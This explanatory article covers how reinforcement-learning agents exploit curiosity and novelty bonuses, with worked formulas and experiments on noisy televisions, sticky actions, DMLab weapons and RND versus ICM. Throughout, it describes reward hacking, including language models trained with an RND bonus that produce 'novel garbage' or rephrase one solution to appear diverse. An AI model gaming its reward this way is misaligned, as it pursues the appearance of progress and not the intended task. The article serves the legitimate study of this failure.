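# How agents exploit curiosity and novelty bonuses

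## What are curiosity and novelty bonuses, and when is one being exploited?

Curiosity and novelty bonuses, also called intrinsic rewards, are extra rewards that a reinforcement-learning agent computes for itself when it encounters something new or surprising. Designers add them so that the agent will explore when rewards for the task itself, called extrinsic rewards, are rare. An agent exploits a bonus when it collects it without doing the useful exploration the designer wanted. For example, it might stay in front of a screen of random static because no two frames are alike.

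### Agents, returns and rare rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a guide to the field's key concepts, describes a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

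The agent's goal is to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A reward 350 steps away counts for about 3% of its original size when γ = 0.99 and about 70% when γ = 0.999. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy from there on. Many algorithms learn an estimate of this function and use it to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than usual.

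An agent needs some reward to learn from. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a maze in the shooting game Doom, with nine rooms joined by corridors. The agent received +1 for finding a vest and nothing for anything else, and from the farthest room even the best route took about 350 steps. An untrained agent that moves at random rarely gets there, and until it does, every policy looks equally bad. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is a harder and more famous case. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random player picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

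A designer could write extra rewards by hand for each stage of such a task, but that means fresh engineering for every environment. The bonus is a general substitute. The main approach, according to a survey by Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, is to add the two rewards with weights. With a single weight on the bonus, the form that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses, the combined reward is

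r = r_task + β · r_bonus

Here r_task is the reward from the environment, r_bonus is the reward the agent computes for itself, and β sets how much the bonus counts. Some designers shrink β as training goes on. The learning algorithm maximises the sum, r, regardless of which term the reward comes from. Exploitation is possible because a policy that raises r through the bonus alone still counts as an improvement.

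### Three basic bonuses

The simplest bonus counts visits. If the agent has visited state s a total of n(s) times, a common choice is

r_bonus = 1/√n(s)

so the first visit pays 1, the fourth pays 1/2 and the hundredth pays 1/10. Some earlier work used 1/n(s), which fades faster. Exact counts are of little use when the agent sees images, because almost no image occurs twice. Researchers then estimate "pseudo-counts" from a statistical model of past observations, so that a new screen which resembles familiar ones already has a count above zero.

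Other bonuses pay for surprise. The agent trains a forward model F, which predicts the next observation from the current observation x and the action a, and the bonus is the size of the model's mistake:

r_bonus = ‖F(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The function φ turns an observation into a list of numbers, called its features. When the features are raw pixels, φ leaves the observation unchanged. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) of Pathak and colleagues computes this prediction error on features that a network learns by looking at two successive observations and guessing which action the agent took between them. Details that don't help with the guess, such as leaves moving in a breeze, should not appear in the features and so should earn no bonus.

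Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced, also pays for prediction error, but the thing to predict is artificial. One neural network, the target T, starts with random parameters and never changes. A second network, the predictor P, learns to copy the target's output on the observations that the agent collects. The bonus is the error in the copy:

r_bonus = ‖P(x) − T(x)‖²

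The predictor copies the target's output well only on observations similar to those it has trained on, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar observation. The output itself carries no meaning. Burda and colleagues tested this by training predictors on images of handwritten digits, mixing zeros with one other digit in varying proportions while keeping the total number of images fixed. The more examples of the other digit a predictor had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit, so at least in this test, the error roughly indicated how many examples the predictor had seen.

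### Why prediction error is an imperfect sign of novelty

A large prediction error does not always mean that the agent has found something new. The RND paper lists four sources of error:

- Too little data: the model has seen few similar examples.
- Randomness: the outcome varies even when the observation and action are the same.
- An inadequate model: it lacks information it would need, or is too simple for the pattern. A model that sees a single frame of a ball in flight, for example, cannot tell which way the ball is moving.
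- Failed optimisation: a good predictor exists within the model's reach, but training does not find it.

Only a shortage of data marks useful novelty. In that case the model learns from each visit, so the error and the bonus fall, and the agent moves on to the next unfamiliar place. The other three causes of error can keep it high however often the agent returns. Suppose a forward model has to predict a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, so a bonus equal to that error stays at 0.25 however many tosses the agent sees.

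Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and can be reduced with more experience. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and no amount of data removes it. An ideal exploration bonus would track only epistemic uncertainty. When a forward-model bonus also picks up aleatoric uncertainty, it creates the noisy-TV problem, in which a surprise-seeking agent is drawn to a source of endless random observations. In a companion paper, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out that a poor learning algorithm, a weak model or a partial view of the environment can cause the same problem even when the environment is not random.

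RND removes two of the four sources of prediction error by design. The target network always gives the same output for the same input, so its output is not random, and the designer can choose a predictor large enough to represent the target. RND still relies on the predictor learning imperfectly. A perfect optimiser might find a predictor that matched the target on every possible input, and the bonus would then vanish even in places the agent had never visited. In the digit experiment, ordinary training did not generalise that well.

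### Evidence that bonuses work

The companion paper also gives the broadest early test of curiosity alone. Burda and colleagues ran agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two mazes, a two-player version of Pong and two simulated robotics tasks. The agents received the forward-model bonus but no task reward and no signal that an episode had ended. The researchers used the game score only to measure how well each agent had played. The curious agent outscored random play in about 75% of the Atari games when it used features learned by guessing the agent's action (inverse-dynamics features), and in 70% when it used features from a fixed random network.

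Random play is a low bar, but in some games the curious agents scored nearly as well as agents trained on the score itself. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and as bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. An agent seeking surprise therefore keeps hitting bricks, which also earns points. The paper suggests that game design may be part of the reason, since designers lay out games so that players see new things as they progress. There is little reason to expect similar results in an environment that nobody designed to be interesting. When novelty doesn't go along with a higher score, or when the agent explores badly, curiosity can do worse than acting at random, as it did in Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

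Bonuses are more directly useful when a task's rewards are sparse. One of the mazes had nine rooms, with a single reward in the farthest. An agent with only the task reward didn't reach it in any trial, but with the bonus added, agents typically learned to reach it every time. The same researchers added the bonus, at a weight of 0.01 and without tuning, in five Atari games with sparse rewards, and scores improved in four.

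The choice of bonus made a large difference on Montezuma's Revenge. RND reached a mean score of 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human and 2,497 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the same learning algorithm without any bonus. An otherwise identical system with a forward-model bonus scored only 400, because random effects in the game kept triggering the bonus. But ICM consistently outperformed RND in *ARM-FM* (2025), which used both as baselines on small grid-world tasks where the agent must find a key and open a door.

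### Exploitation and learning failure

An agent with a bonus can explore badly for two reasons. In exploitation, the behaviour that earns the most bonus is useless, so even an agent that learned perfectly would explore badly. In a learning failure, the bonus rewards useful exploration, but the agent fails to learn it.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, isolated exploitation by leaving out learning. They imagined a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent must choose one of two permanent modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. Play doesn't reveal this, but keeps the display showing random digits and colours, generated by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

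Inspection is better exploration than playing because an agent that has inspected can simulate everything a playing agent would have seen, since it knows the display's rule and hears the same alarm. A playing agent cannot work out what inspection would have revealed, because however long it has waited in silence, the alarm may be late or may never come. Even so, over any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the count-based bonus skips inspection. A blank display repeats one observation, whose bonus keeps shrinking, while the active display spreads visits over several observations. A bonus for surprise leads to the same choice at every discount factor between 0 and 1. These results are proofs about exact optima in one invented machine, so they give no rate at which trained agents skip inspection, but they do show that learning to maximise these bonuses better would not make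 an agent inspect.

In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) added an RND bonus when training language models on mathematics problems, where a program checks each final answer. When every answer could earn the bonus, training became unstable because a model could raise its reward by producing what they call "novel garbage". After they restricted the bonus to correct answers, the wording became more varied, but accuracy was slightly lower than in the same training without a bonus. They suggest one possible reason is that a model can learn to make its answers look more diverse by rephrasing a single solution strategy instead of finding new ones.

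Whether an agent can exploit a bonus also depends on the environment. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an automated search over four generic drives, which found an intrinsic reward that helped PPO on the training tasks and on one task outside the search. When the environment offered a reset action that was absent during the search, learning collapsed, and PPO did worse with the intrinsic reward than with the task reward alone. Good results in one set of environments are therefore weak evidence that a bonus is safe in another.

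Learning failures have other causes. A bonus has to fade as the agent gains experience, so the reward for the same action keeps changing. In the 54-environment study, Burda and colleagues identify this as a difficulty for reinforcement learning and describe several ways to stabilize training, such as rescaling the rewards and running many copies of the environment in parallel. On Super Mario Bros., they raised the number of copies from 128 to 2,048 without changing the bonus, and the agent explored much more of the game and discovered 11 levels. The smaller run had evidently been held back by learning rather than by a bad incentive. However, the runs were compared at equal numbers of training updates, so the agent in the larger run had also trained on sixteen times as much play.

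The distinction matters because more data and steadier training can fix a learning failure, but if the behaviour with the highest reward is useless, they only help the agent find it sooner. Some cases are hard to classify. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last room lies behind two locked doors. To reach it, the agent must leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that their RND agent rarely stumbled on this plan. It would have received a novelty bonus for reaching the locked room, but the incentive to save the keys was too small to outweigh the immediate rewards for using them.

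## Why does random noise trap an agent that is rewarded for surprise?

Random noise traps a surprise-seeking agent because part of the bonus from the noise never fades, so the agent can keep collecting it for as long as it stays.

### What a perfect model still pays

Suppose the forward model has finished learning and is as good as any model could be. In their 54-environment study, Burda and colleagues define the bonus in general form as the surprisal, −log p̂(x′), where p̂(x′) is the probability that the model gave to the next observation x′ before the agent saw it. An outcome that the model was sure of pays nothing, and an outcome it thought unlikely pays a lot. If p is the true distribution of outcomes for a given observation and action, the average bonus is

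E[−log p̂(x′)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p̂)

The first term, H(p) = −Σ p(x′) log p(x′), is the entropy of the transition, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. Training can remove the second term but not the first, so the agent still receives an average bonus of H(p) when the model is perfect. A transition with only one possible outcome has zero entropy. With natural logarithms, a fair coin toss has an entropy of about 0.69, and a screen of 200 independent random black-or-white pixels has 200 times as much, about 139. Once the model is good everywhere, the agent gets the largest average bonus by seeking out the transition with the highest entropy.

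The divergence is the part worth rewarding, because it measures how much the model still has to learn. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) point out that the surprise bonus is always at least as large as this divergence, and that in a random environment the two don't converge, even with infinite experience.

Most agents use squared error instead of surprisal. The model then makes a single guess F about the features φ(x′) of the next observation. If μ is the true average of those features, the expected bonus is

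E‖F − φ(x′)‖² = E‖φ(x′) − μ‖² + ‖F − μ‖²

The best possible guess is F = μ, which makes the second term zero and leaves only the first, the variance of the outcome. The two versions are closely related because surprisal reduces to squared error (up to constants) when the model assumes a bell curve of fixed width around its guess.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, but variance also depends on how different the outcomes look. If a transition leads to screen A with probability q and otherwise to screen B, its variance is q(1 − q)‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖². The agent therefore gets a large bonus every time it sees a coin toss between two very different screens, but almost none if the screens are nearly identical.

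In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) checked that trained networks behave this way in an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits and no agent. If the first image was a 0, the second was the same image, and if the first was a 1, the second was a random digit from 2 to 9. A network trained on squared error learned to predict the repeated zeros but could not reduce its error on the random pairs, so those pairs would have kept giving an agent a much larger bonus.

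### Ten rooms and a television

A permanent bonus can be small and still win. Imagine ten rooms that each pay a bonus of 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. However often the agent returns, one room pays at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 in total, so all ten together pay at most 20. Nearby is a television showing random static, which pays 0.25 at every step for ever, the same as the squared error on a fair coin toss. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, watching it is worth

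0.25 + 0.25γ + 0.25γ² + … = 0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 25

This comparison overstates the rooms' value because it doesn't discount their bonuses. If each visit takes one step and the agent visits the rooms in the best order, discounting reduces their value to about 17.5. Making the agent more far-sighted doesn't help, because at γ = 0.999 the television is worth 250 and the rooms are still worth at most 20.

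An agent can switch between visiting rooms and watching the television. If moving between them took no time, the best plan would be to visit every room twice, earning 1 and then 1/2, and then stay at the television, since a third visit earns no more than the static. But travel usually takes time. Ignoring discounting, two visits to a new room earn 1.5, which is 1 more than two steps of static. The agent loses 0.25 in missed static for each step it spends walking there and back, so a trip to a single room isn't worthwhile if the walking takes more than four steps. An agent that finds the television early may therefore have little reason to look further.

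The agent is exploiting the bonus, since watching the television is the policy with the highest return. *BAMDP Shaping*, a 2024 paper on intrinsic rewards, calls this reward hacking because the forward model's error is highest in front of the screen and never decreases there, although watching brings no useful information. Rescaling the bonus doesn't help, because dividing every bonus by the same number still leaves the television with the largest one.

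Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built a 30-by-30 grid world in which an agent could make this mistake. Each cell displayed a pattern of 200 black-or-white pixels. In one half of the grid each cell's pattern stayed fixed, while in the other half the pixels changed at random on every visit. A model learned to predict each cell's pattern from its position, and the bonus was the size of the model's error (not squared). The model's best guess for a random pixel is 0.5, so its error on a random cell never falls below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07.

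The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary. Within a few thousand of its 35,000 steps, it had stopped visiting the predictable half. By the end, the model's average error on the predictable cells was 7.11, no better than guessing 0.5 for every pixel. With an agent that moved at random, the error was only 2.35, because that agent entered the predictable half often enough for the model to learn something about it. Noise filled half of this world and the agent started in it, so the result shows how complete the trap can be, but it is weak evidence of how often agents meet such traps elsewhere.

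### From the 1991 papers to the noisy TV

This weakness dates back almost to the first curiosity rewards. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding an agent whenever its world model's predictions failed to match reality. This reward was also supposed to produce the "boredom" in the title. As the model improved in one situation, the reward there would fall and the agent would move on to something it could not yet predict.

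In a second paper that year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) described the flaw in this plan. In a random environment, the agent will concentrate on the parts that are inherently unpredictable, and will keep being rewarded even though the model has no prospect of improving. The paper proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead of its error. Schmidhuber (2006) later wrote in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* that the original scheme had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a model with a high error would improve.

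The television example came later, and its exact origin is unclear. Recent work such as *Beyond Noisy-TVs* cites Burda and colleagues' 2018 research for the noisy-TV problem, but Burda and colleagues already called it "a common thought experiment" in the 54-environment study. Their television changes channel at random when the agent presses a button. The RND paper, from later the same year, describes the simpler case of a screen showing white noise and adds that a coin flip would attract the agent just as well. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also use the broader term "stochastic trap" for any source of randomness that holds an agent's attention.

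By then interest in prediction error had revived, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues credit to the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Burda and colleagues did not see any of their agents get trapped by noise in the games of the 54-environment study, so they put a television in a maze to demonstrate the problem.

### Traps in a deterministic world

A partial view or a weak model can trap an agent in the same way without any randomness. Suppose a lamp switches between on and off at every seventh step, and the forward model sees only the current frame. The frame doesn't show how long ago the lamp last changed, so the model can do no better than predict a 1/7 chance of a change at each step. This leaves an average squared error of 1/7 × 6/7, or about 0.12, however long the model trains. A model that remembered the last seven frames could predict the lamp perfectly, and the bonus would disappear.

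Real games hide information in the same way. In Montezuma's Revenge, the screen shows how many keys the player is holding but, as Burda and colleagues note, not which doors the player has opened. A model that uses only the current screen therefore cannot always predict what the next room will look like.

A model can also have all the inputs it needs and still be too simple to use them. For example, suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. If all four switch combinations are equally common, the best linear rule (a weighted sum of the two switch positions plus a constant) predicts 0.5 every time. Its squared error is 0.25, the same as for a coin toss, although the lamp is not random. A small neural network could learn the lamp's rule exactly.

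Mavor-Parker and colleagues put these cases into one formula by splitting the expected squared error into three parts, which come from noise in the environment, the limits of the model (its bias), and the limited sample of experience it was trained on (its statistical variance). Only the third part is worth seeking, but the bonus is the sum of all three. A better model or a longer memory can remove a trap caused by the model's limits, but not one caused by real noise.

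### The doorway in Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known case in an ordinary benchmark comes from Atari games. These games are largely deterministic, so an agent can sometimes score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. To prevent this, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced sticky actions, where the game has a fixed probability at each time step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Burda and colleagues used a probability of 0.25 in the RND experiments.

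The researchers compared RND with a forward-model bonus in six games where rewards are hard to find, changing only the prediction task. RND's predictor sees an observation and must copy its random features. The forward-model version had to predict the random features of the next observation from the current observation and the action. The learning algorithm, reward scaling, separate value estimates for bonus and task reward, and treatment of episode endings stayed the same. They expected similar results except where the forward-model agent could exploit randomness in the game.

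By the end of training in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent was moving back and forth between two rooms. When it stood close to the boundary, sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether one more step would take it across. Sticky actions add some randomness everywhere in the game, but in most places a repeated action only shifts the character by a few pixels. At the boundary, a repeated action can change which room fills the screen, so the bonus is much larger, as the variance formula above shows.

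This behaviour is why the forward-model agent scored 400, against RND's 8,152. The agent did worse than PPO with no bonus, even though it was also receiving the game's own rewards at twice the weight of the bonus. (RND's score was a record for its time, but *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports 11,618 in the same sticky-action set-up with another exploration method.) Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall. The table gives the mean final scores in those three games and in Venture, where the forward-model bonus worked well.

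| Game | Forward-model bonus | RND | PPO, no bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 400 | 8,152 | 2,497 |
| Private Eye | 33 | 8,666 | 105 |
| Pitfall | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Venture | 1,712 | 1,859 | 0 |

The scores in Pitfall provide no evidence about the trap, because none of the three agents found any positive reward there. In Private Eye, the gap is as clear as in Montezuma's Revenge.

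The comparison changed the whole prediction task, so the scores alone cannot prove that sticky actions were the cause. Jarrett and colleagues tested the effect of sticky actions using BYOL-Explore, a newer and stronger forward-model agent that predicts its own learned features of future observations. Without sticky actions, it explored Montezuma's Revenge well. With sticky actions and only the bonus, it stopped making progress almost immediately, and adding the task reward helped only slightly.

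The same weakness appeared where the randomness was part of the game. In Bank Heist, the player robs banks while avoiding the police, and nobody can predict where the next banks will appear or where bombs will explode. BYOL-Explore scored poorly there even without sticky actions. In a small maze with four blocks in the way, the agent got past all four when they behaved predictably, but rarely got much beyond the second when they drifted at random.

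Randomness doesn't ruin every curious agent. Sticky actions were also on in Venture, where the forward-model agent nearly matched RND and PPO without a bonus scored zero. *See, Hear, Explore* (2020) tested a bonus based on associations between images and sounds in Atari games and found similar trends with and without sticky actions, again at a probability of 0.25. The difference is likely because a repeated button press matters only where it can change much of what the agent sees, and some games have fewer such places.

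## How do agents create their own novelty?

An agent creates its own novelty when one of its actions reliably produces something unpredictable or unfamiliar, such as a new picture on a screen. It can then collect the bonus by repeating that action instead of going anywhere new.

### Noise in one place and noise on demand

A doorway or a wall of static rewards a surprise-seeking agent only while the agent is there. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* calls this state noise, meaning that the next observation is unpredictable in certain states, whatever the agent does. The paper contrasts it with action-triggered noise, which most papers call action-dependent noise, where the next observation is unpredictable after a certain action, such as pressing a remote control that switches the randomness on. If the agent carries the source with it, that action works in every state, so walking, turning and opening doors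 all compete with it.

For a perfect planner, a portable television is slightly better than a fixed one. In the ten-room example, a trip to a new room was worthwhile only if the walk there and back took fewer than four steps. With a portable television the agent doesn't have to walk back, so rooms almost four steps away are worth visiting, instead of almost two. A learning agent is worse off with a portable television, because it discovers the source of noise almost immediately. If it starts by choosing at random among seven actions, it triggers the noise on about one step in seven, long before it first reaches a distant room.

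Action-dependent noise also gets past ICM's main defence, which is to learn features by predicting the agent's action. If a picture changes only when the agent presses a button, the change is the best evidence that the agent pressed it, so the features have to encode the picture. ICM therefore keeps this noise, although it discards variation that doesn't depend on the action, as Joseph, Fechner and colleagues point out in *CIG* (2026).

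### The television in the Unity maze

Burda and colleagues put their television in the nine-room maze from the 54-environment study. They had built the maze with the Unity game engine and placed a single reward in the farthest room. The agent could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. They added a fifth action that changed the television to a random channel. They trained agents on the task reward plus a forward-model bonus, using either inverse-dynamics features or features from a fixed random network, and compared them with the same agents in a maze without the television.

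The television drastically slowed learning, but with enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The task reward probably helped, since an agent that found the goal by chance then had a reason to leave the screen. Burda and colleagues generally averaged three runs per curve, which is too few to tell how often agents learn to leave it.

Later accounts often leave out the agents that recovered. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) describes the agent in this experiment as learning to switch channels forever. The result supports only the weaker claim that the television delayed success and made it less reliable.

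### The weapon in the DMLab mazes

Savinov and colleagues came across similar behaviour while testing ICM in DeepMind Lab (DMLab), a simulator of 3D mazes. Each episode had a new layout and wall textures, and the agent had two minutes to reach a goal as many times as it could. Each success earned +10 and moved the agent to a random place in the maze. One of its nine actions fired a weapon, which did not help it find the goal.

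In the harder mazes, the ICM agent learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. The experiment used the standard action set from earlier work, which was not picked to make ICM fail, so it is better evidence than the Unity maze that such traps occur in practice.

The shots changed what the agent saw. In the blog post *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) describe the weapon as a laser-like gadget that tags walls. They think an agent could in theory predict the result of a shot, but only with a deeper knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. If so, the weapon kept surprising the agent because the forward model was too weak, which could happen even if the environment wasn't random.

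The damage was clearest when Savinov and colleagues removed the task reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered. The ICM agent scored 72, while PPO without any bonus, which had no reward to learn from, scored 191. ICM's coverage rose early in training and then fell. Removing the fire action hardly helped, as ICM scored 87 and PPO 217. Videos showed the ICM agent staying close to the walls instead. The researchers suggest that the agent can change its view the most near a textured wall, which makes the next image harder to predict and gives the agent another easy source of surprise.

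### Televisions added to the DMLab mazes

In the paper's supplement, the same researchers covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a television. In three versions, a special action switched the screen to a random picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal images. In the fourth, the screen showed new random static at every step, whatever the agent did. In the fifth, the static changed only when the agent used the special action.

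The table shows the average reward in mazes where the agent always started well away from the goal. Episodic curiosity, the paper's own method, gives a bonus for observations that seem several steps away from anything in a memory of the current episode. The position bonus rewards visiting new parts of the maze and uses the agent's true coordinates, which the other methods don't have.

| Television | PPO, no bonus | ICM | Episodic curiosity | Position bonus |
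|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 8.6 | 11.2 | 40.5 | 54.3 |
| 3 pictures, on demand | 6.5 | 3.8 | 20.5 | 35.4 |
| 10 pictures, on demand | 8.3 | 4.7 | 17.8 | 35.9 |
| 30 pictures, on demand | 6.3 | 4.9 | 16.8 | 36.3 |
| Static at every step | 8.7 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 35.5 |
| Static on demand | 6.1 | 5.7 | 12.5 | 35.4 |

Without a television in the environment, ICM had a small and uncertain advantage over plain PPO. It scored below PPO in every version with a television, even when the television had only three pictures.

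Not all of the losses come from exploitation. The position bonus doesn't reward watching television, yet the agent that used it lost about a third of its reward. The screen hid part of the maze and added changing, irrelevant pixels, which presumably made navigation harder to learn. In mazes where the agent could start near the goal, PPO without a bonus fell from 27.0 to between 8.5 and 11.6, and ICM fell from 23.8 to between 6.9 and 10.5. PPO's drop suggests that curiosity doesn't account for all of ICM's loss.

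Static that changes at every step adds the same average bonus whatever the agent does, so in episodes of fixed length it shouldn't change which policy is best, although it can drown out the useful part of the bonus. Static on demand instead rewards the action that triggers it. Episodic curiosity did much worse with static on demand than with static at every step (12.5 against 26.0), but for ICM the difference was too small to mean much.

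### Three televisions

Whether a television fools an agent depends on what it shows and on how the agent computes its bonus.

The first television to consider has only a few channels and switches between them at random. Savinov and Lillicrap point out that even when the agent has seen every show, it still cannot predict which one comes next, so a forward model keeps making errors. Suppose there are k equally likely pictures and the squared distance between any two of them is D². By the variance formula, each press then pays a lasting average bonus of

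(k − 1)/(2k) · D²

This bonus is about 0.33D² for three pictures and 0.45D² for ten, and it never exceeds 0.5D². Three pictures therefore give the agent two-thirds of the bonus that an unlimited supply of equally different ones would.

A novelty bonus fades on this television because the pictures become familiar. If there are k pictures and the bonus is 1/√n for a picture seen n times, the bonus for a press is about √(k/N) after N presses, or about 0.03 for ten pictures and 10,000 presses. RND's bonus fades for the same reason. According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, earlier experiments found that agents using visit counts reliably avoided noisy televisions in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds.

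The bonus may take a long time to fade, however. If the agent carries the television around and counts whole observations, 30 pictures and 1,000 positions make 30,000 different observations. In Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine, the display that draws a count-seeking agent away from inspection has only four possible observations. In the long run, the average bonus per step falls to zero under every policy.

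If the television shows an unlimited supply of random images, a bonus based on a forward model's error fails for the same reason as before. Exact counts also keep rewarding the agent, because every image counts as a first visit. RND can fail too. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid world, each visit to a noisy cell produced a new pattern of random pixels. When RND received those pixels as input, the noise trapped the agent, just as it trapped one rewarded for the forward model's error.

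An agent can create endless novelty without randomness, for example by pressing a button that adds one to a seven-digit counter on a screen. A forward model that has learned to add one can predict every screen, so its bonus disappears. An exact count-based bonus is 1 for each of ten million presses, because no number appears twice. With γ = 0.99, pressing the button is worth about 100, four times as much as the static in the earlier example. RND's bonus might fade, since the numbers look alike and the predictor could learn to copy the target on all of them. The bonus would take much longer to fade if the screen showed an endless film with new scenery in every frame.

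A fixed order helps a forward model only if the model can learn it. A computer can produce static from a fixed mathematical rule, so that each image completely determines the next. A network that cannot learn the rule will have as much prediction error as if the static were truly random. The DMLab weapon may be a milder case of this.

| Television | Forward-model error | Exact visit counts | RND |
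|---|---|---|---|
| A few images in random order | Keeps paying | Fades | Fades |
| Unlimited random images | Keeps paying | Keeps paying | Can keep paying |
| Endless new images in a fixed order | Fades if the model can learn the order | Keeps paying | Pays while the images look unfamiliar |

Papers do not always define the noisy-TV problem the same way. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) describes it as a screen that shows unique images indefinitely, which covers the last two rows but not the first. Anyone claiming that a bonus "solves the noisy TV" therefore needs to specify what the screen showed.

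An agent that watches the counter does learn how part of its environment works. *BAMDP Shaping* measures the value of information by how much it can increase the agent's future return. By that standard, what the agent learns from a television has no value if it cannot help with the task.

### How later tests inject noise

Researchers now often add action-dependent noise to an existing environment and compare the results with those from the original. Mavor-Parker and colleagues did this in MiniGrid mazes with four and six rooms, counting how many different states each agent visited. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error explored well without the noise, but explored little when an action could trigger it.

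*Beyond Noisy-TVs* compares both types of noise in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states. For state noise, a wall in the middle room shows new random pixels at every step. For action noise, choosing the idle action replaces the agent's entire view with a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images. The photographs generally impaired the existing bonuses more than the wall did.

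The same paper uses the photographs in Atari games, after adding two idle actions to each game so that waiting remains useful. It also tests a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The agent gets an extra control for this task. Whenever it sets the control above zero, the car's true state freezes and the agent sees random numbers instead, so it can't collect noise and make progress in the same step.

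Joseph and colleagues leave more of the view intact. In two of their MiniGrid tasks, the "drop" action gives the visible floor new random colours. In a third, the agent needs to recognise a green goal tile on the floor, so the action recolours an added orb instead. They describe dropping as irrelevant to all three tasks, but in one of them the agent has to move a ball that blocks a door, which would normally involve dropping it. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the walls change colour whenever one component of the robot's action passes a threshold. The robot can trigger this while staying in place, but it may also do so while walking.

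The last test adds noise to an action the agent needs. A robot arm presses buttons in a 3-by-3 grid, and each press switches that button and its neighbours on or off. The aim is to reach as many of the 512 patterns as possible. Pressing the centre button also changes the robot's colours at random. RND and ICM had almost no successes in the noisy MiniGrid tasks, but here RND kept most of its coverage and ICM lost only a moderate amount. One likely reason is that the arm has to move to the button before each press, while a MiniGrid agent can use the drop action at every step. Pressing the centre button also changes the puzzle, so even an agent that presses it only for the colours makes some progress.

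## Can a policy exploit errors in the novelty estimate itself?

A policy can exploit errors in the novelty estimate because training it to maximise the estimate steers it towards states that look newer than they are. Exact visit counts avoid this problem, but in large state spaces a neural network or density model (a statistical model of how common each observation is) has to estimate novelty.

### How maximising picks out errors

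Suppose 1,000 states are equally familiar and each should receive a bonus of 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 0.26. A policy that maximises the estimate goes to that state, although it is no newer than the other 999. The policy would even choose that state over a new one with a correctly estimated bonus of 0.2. The largest error grows with the number of states, so the highest estimate is about 0.18 with ten states and about 0.34 with a million.

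An overestimate of novelty often corrects itself. The estimator trains on what the agent sees, so visits to an overrated state should lower its bonus, though the agent wastes some time there. An underestimate can last longer because the agent has little reason to visit the state and collect the data that would correct it. A policy can keep exploiting an error only if the estimate stays too high however often the agent returns.

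The errors can be large. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) compared estimated bonuses with true visit counts in a 42-by-42 grid world that the agent saw as images. Pseudo-counts from PixelCNN, a density model for images, gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times, when the correct bonuses were 1 and 0.2. RND followed the true counts better, but with a lot of scatter.

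A density model yields valid pseudo-counts only if it outputs proper probabilities, raises a state's probability after every repeat visit, and updates exactly once per visit. The last condition rules out the standard way of training neural networks, which uses batches of past experience.

### RND in front of a television

RND's target network is fixed, so the same image always produces the same prediction target. But if the images themselves are random, the predictor gets an unfamiliar input at every step. Its error falls only if it learns to match the target on random images it has never seen.

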